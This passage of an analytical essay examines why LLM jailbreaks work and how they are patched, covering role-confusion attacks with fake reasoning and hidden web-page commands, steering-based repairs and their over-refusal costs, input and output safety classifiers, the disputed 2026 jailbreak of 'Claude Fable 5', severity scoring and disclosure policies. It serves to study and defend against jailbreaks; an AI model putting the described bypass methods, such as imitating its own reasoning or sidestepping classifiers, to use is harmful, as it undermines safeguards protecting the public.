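Role confusion might also explain why jailbreaks work when they fake the model's earlier agreement or fill the prompt with sample exchanges, since both imitate another speaker inside the user's message. The researchers argue that such attacks exploit the same flaw, but they tested only fake reasoning and commands hidden in web pages. Ciphers and past-tense questions don't imitate anyone, so they probably work for a different reason.

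### A limit of the architecture or of the training

Ye and colleagues call the flaw structural. They argue that tags and style activate the same internal feature, that style outweighs tags when they conflict, and that a model therefore has no secure way to tell a real speaker from an imitation. Developers can train models to recognise known attacks, but each new wording may need its own training. Such training can also undermine the purpose of roles, because a model that learns to distrust anything resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning.

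*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a follow-up essay from June 2026, reports that leading closed models now mostly resist the fake-reasoning attack. It suggests that these models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, rather than to read the tags correctly. That is plausible, but outsiders can't run the probes on closed models to check. The essay also cites a May 2026 test in which automated prompt injections still succeeded 11% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% on GPT-5.4.

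The evidence points more to a flaw in how models currently learn roles than to a limit of the architecture. The probes could identify the tag around neutral text, so information about tags reaches the activations. Tags also had more influence after rewording removed the style, and the reworded reasoning scored 63% as user text. Training conversations give a model little reason to rely on tags, because style and tag nearly always agree in them. The researchers had to use neutral text to keep this overlap from misleading their probes.

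The probes show that style and tags overlap along the directions the probes use, but another part of the network's activations might still distinguish them. Researchers could look for this more reliable signal by training a probe on text whose style and tag disagree.

Better training may still be hard to design. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to separate roles learned shortcuts based on a text's position. Other researchers have proposed marking each token's role in the numbers that represent it, which would change the model's input as well as its training. Ye and colleagues did not test these proposals, and they leave open how design and training could achieve a clean separation. If one of these proposals made the probes follow the tags and also stopped unfamiliar imitations, the flaw would be structural but fixable. Even then, the model would lack the kind of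 guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database.

### One repair for many attacks

A shared mechanism suggests a structural flaw because training against individual prompts can leave it unchanged, so any new prompt that triggers it will still work. But it gives developers a single place to intervene. If role-play, rewriting and code attacks all depend on a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing, strengthening that connection could replace three separate patches. Attackers who have the weights can intervene there too and disable refusals altogether, as Arditi and colleagues did.

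Successful jailbreaks all end with the model complying, so they will have some similarities even if their causes differ. Two software faults can crash a program in the same way and still need different fixes. Evidence of a shared flaw is therefore more convincing when one repair stops several families of jailbreaks without making the model refuse harmless requests.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how precise internal repairs are. They ran 15,314 prompts on eight open models and selected 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given a usable harmful answer. For each case they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests. Five of the harmless requests had the same structure as the original prompt, and the other five reused its alarming words.

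They then tested four methods that adjust a model's activations as it runs. AST always pushes towards refusal, while the other three vary the push according to the input or limit it. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful requests refused, including the original, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
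|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

All four methods blocked many more harmful variants, and all four caused some over-refusal. AST, which applies a constant push, did the most damage, making Gemma refuse more than 70% of the harmless requests. AlphaSteer did far better on Qwen, where it blocked almost as many harmful requests as AST and reduced compliance with harmless ones by only 4.4 percentage points. On Llama, it reduced that compliance by 23.3 points, mostly because the model began refusing harmless requests with the same structure as harmful ones.

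General ability tests can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless requests it accepted fell by 26.3 points. AlphaSteer showed the opposite pattern, lowering Mistral's score by 10.3 points on MMLU but by only 3.4 on nearby harmless requests.

Canesse and colleagues tested only adjustments made while a model runs, mainly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so retraining may cause less damage. Chua and colleagues' method did well on two standard tests of over-refusal, but those tests don't pair each jailbreak with harmless requests that closely resemble it. Ben-Tov and colleagues used only general tests to measure the side effects of weakening attention, and tests of that kind failed to reveal CAST's effect on Llama.

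## Whether a filter outside the model counts as a fix

Changing a model's weights or activations to stop a jailbreak can alter how it handles unrelated requests. A developer can avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and adding safety classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. The jailbreak may then fail on the developer's service even though it would still work on the model alone.

### How safety classifiers work

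A typical system has two classifiers. The first scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold. The second scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. CNAS notes that some developers also run classifiers on the model's activations.

When filters are added outside the model, an attacker has to defeat several systems with one prompt. Suppose a disguised request gets past the model's own refusals half the time and past each of two classifiers 5% of the time. If the three fail independently, one attempt in 800 succeeds. If any disguise that fools one classifier also fools the other, one in 40 succeeds. The second figure may be more realistic for encoded requests, since a code that one classifier cannot read may also be unreadable to the other.

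The threshold determines how many attacks the classifier misses and how many harmless requests it blocks. For example, suppose scores average 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, both on bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a jailbreak lowers the average for harmful requests to 2.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Plain harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
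|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 6.7% |

These numbers are invented, and good classifiers separate the two groups much better. But if the two groups' scores overlap at all, lowering the threshold catches more disguised requests and also increases over-refusal.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless and calls them a "safety margin". The jailbreaks it grades as "minor" only get the model to answer requests within this margin.

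A developer can also retrain the classifier to separate the two groups better, which reduces both kinds of error. A patch that teaches the classifier to recognise an attack should block more of it without blocking more harmless requests, whereas a patch that only lowers the threshold blocks more of both, as the table shows.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published the first results for its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, including imitations of known jailbreaks, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more computing. In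 the public challenge that followed, four people got the system to answer all eight forbidden questions.

A successor from January 2026 judges each answer together with the request, because attackers had learned to make each look harmless on its own. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, that is about 5,000 mistaken refusals, compared with 38,000 at the older system's rate. According to CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones.

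How much hours of testing can reveal depends on the testers' methods. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger automated attack that improves its prompts using only the responses an outsider can see. In April its testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's classifiers were not protecting that model, so the result doesn't refute the January tests, but it shows how quickly such results can become outdated.

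A jailbreak that gets past the filter may give the attacker a fully capable model. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that complicated prompts made the small Haiku 4.5 much worse at its tasks. However, the strongest models lost almost none of their ability under the most advanced jailbreaks.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

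US officials soon learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It suspected that no company could currently achieve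 perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and it objected to recalling a widely used model over such a finding.

The dispute may also have been about how Anthropic responded. Willison (2026) quotes a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough.

Anthropic's later tests support its claim that the reported outputs were not especially dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. But these tests covered only what the Amazon researchers obtained from particular code, so they don't show what the same technique would have produced from code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

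Over about two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the 99% figure shows

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It adds that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The announcement doesn't give the number of prompts tested. A tester would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to support a figure above 99% with 95% confidence.

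The announcement also gives no separate result for variants. If the test prompts covered many codebases and wordings that the classifier had not seen in training, 99% would be a good result on the variant test. If the prompts stayed close to the original report, 99% would show only that the published exploit no longer works. Iranmanesh and colleagues' software repairs often passed that weaker check but failed against a new exploit.

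Variants are a particular worry here because the technique closely resembles ordinary programming work. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and many other programming tasks also involve finding flaws. The classifier therefore has to distinguish legitimate requests from attacks that may contain nearly the same words.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so at least part of the improvement may have come from blocking more requests of every kind in that area. Outsiders can't tell how much without the block rates before and after the change. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined both sets of safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is useful outside support for the system as a whole, but it doesn't answer the question about variants.

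The figure doesn't measure the underlying model's behavior. Anthropic describes the repair as a new classifier and doesn't mention retraining Fable 5. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found capable of identifying the same vulnerabilities. A blocked user might still get the answer if Opus 4.8's own safeguards allow it. This design makes sense if the aim is to withhold only the abilities that set Fable 5 apart from other models, but that aim is narrower than preventing the output.

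The meaning of "jailbreak" can change with the layer being tested, as in a separate dispute over Fable 5. Soon after the model's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken it with a set of cooperating AI agents. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a true jailbreak because the attack had not bypassed the separate classifiers. Schneier (2026) called the model jailbroken in the title of *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, although one reader commented that the attack seemed to need many tricks and skills that most users lack.

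Both descriptions could be accurate. If Pliny's prompts got past the model's refusals but not the classifiers, the service still withheld the most dangerous material even though the safety training had failed. A company deciding whether to keep the service running mainly needs to know that the material was withheld, but a researcher studying the training method needs to know that the training failed.

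Old jailbreaks seem to work less often on Anthropic's newer models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* (2026) tested a catalogue of known attacks and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut testing short. The counts can't show whether the decline came from better training or better filters.

### How far safeguards differ

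FAR.AI's comparison from July 2026 puts a price on each company's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak:

| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
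| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The last two figures are estimated minimums because no attack succeeded. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that they deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A model can therefore resist every attack in the test and still have a universal jailbreak that someone finds by another method.

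A weakness common to all language models does not easily explain the gap between $58 and $14,000. In the 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI attributes improvements mainly to effort and investment. In his data, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in models' resistance to jailbreaks. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

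Protection also varies within a single company's products because developers concentrate on the subjects they consider most dangerous. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A filter that covers biology closely would produce this pattern, but so would safety training with many more biology examples. If the filter is responsible, the ten-minute figure may better reflect how hard it is to bypass the model's own refusals.

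Newer models still have measurable failure rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success within 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. A company can prevent some of these repeated attempts by banning the accounts that make them, which is another safeguard outside the model.

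Most jailbreak tests measure the model and its filters together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index and compares refusals by the interface with refusals by the model. Separating the two would help researchers see whether a fix changed the model or its filters.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

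| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

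The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational only. Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it.

Capability gain depends on which other tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with an imaginary jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability in Log4j. In December 2021, before any other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today its severity level would be zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall to zero even if nobody has fixed anything and it still works as well as before.

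None of the axes measures how hard the jailbreak is to fix. Assessors may raise the level if no near-term mitigation exists, but they don't have to.

Leaving out how long a jailbreak works before it is patched can distort the result considerably. Suppose two jailbreaks have the same scores and cause harm at the same rate, but a patch stops one after two days and the other after six months. The second does about 90 times as much harm in total. On a four-level scale where each level is five times as serious as the last, that difference is worth nearly three levels.

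It is reasonable to record fixability separately from the main score and update it after testing. Someone has to decide within hours whether to wake the engineers, when nobody may know how long a repair will take. Asking for an early guess could also tempt a company to call every jailbreak easy to fix. Fixability still needs to be recorded because a government deciding whether to suspend a model needs to know how long the danger will last.

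Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system like the one used for software vulnerabilities. Its main criteria are capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's earlier axes.

### What companies ask researchers to report

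Companies' bug-bounty rules also reward jailbreaks that work broadly. An early Anthropic programme offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar challenge for an updated version of the Constitutional Classifiers before its deployment. Paying outsiders to attack a filter before release is sensible, but a programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks would pay nothing for a narrow one that exposes a deep weakness.

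The rules for ordinary software bugs depend more on causes. Under its public policy of May 2026, Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying issue. Under the same policy, it may also treat reports of one kind of bypass in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates, because it is already working on "a more holistic fix". Anthropic can apply such a rule to code because engineers can trace each bug to its source, but to apply it to jailbreaks, the company would have to know which ones share a cause inside the model.

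That policy excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by email. Anthropic later opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it unusually open because anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. OpenAI and Anthropic both require confidentiality agreements for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks, so participants can't freely publish evidence about whether a patch held.

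Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' Rapid Response classifier did roughly that for close variants. But a filter that works quickly doesn't contradict Google if the company means fixing the model itself, which may well take much longer.

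### Jailbreaks that nobody can inspect

Some researchers withhold a jailbreak to keep criminals from using it, which also prevents others from checking how hard it is to fix. In July 2026, someone publicly claimed that a withheld jailbreak was nearly unpatchable. The claim remains unconfirmed, and a persuasive demonstration would have to include failed attempts to patch the jailbreak.

A jailbreak can also survive for months because nobody acts on the report. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that a security researcher was complaining that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company does not answer emails about it. In July, the researcher and collaborators from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the chatbots' protections. If the complaint is accurate, neglect would explain the jailbreak's survival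 just as well as a structural flaw would. Similarly, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

*From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a jailbreak template that worked on several companies' models. Its author shared the template only with the developers who could be reached, but says that every technique in it had already been published. Defences against each technique might exist and still fail against the combination, so knowing the techniques doesn't settle whether a patch would work.

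An independent organisation could test such claims without publishing the method. It would keep the jailbreak confidential, let the developer issue a patch, and then try variants the developer had not seen. The CERT Coordination Center has handled secret software vulnerabilities since 1988, though it usually arranges fixes and disclosure. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the tool depends on companies choosing to take part.

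### Models that anyone can download

A company can enforce a filter only on computers it controls. People who download an open model can run it without any classifier, even if the developer supplied one with the weights. They can also force the model to start its response with words they choose, even if the developer's own interface blocks this. A hosting company can add its own filters, but an attacker can run the model elsewhere.

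Attackers who have the weights can also change the model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says such attackers "can remove any guardrails" and that developers have made much less progress against this kind of attack. He also says open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The developer of an open model therefore has two lasting options, which are to train refusals that are harder to bypass or remove, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model would be equally exposed if someone stole its weights. Even without a theft, the filters on Fable 5 don't protect against misuse by someone with access to Mythos 5, which runs the same model with fewer safeguards.
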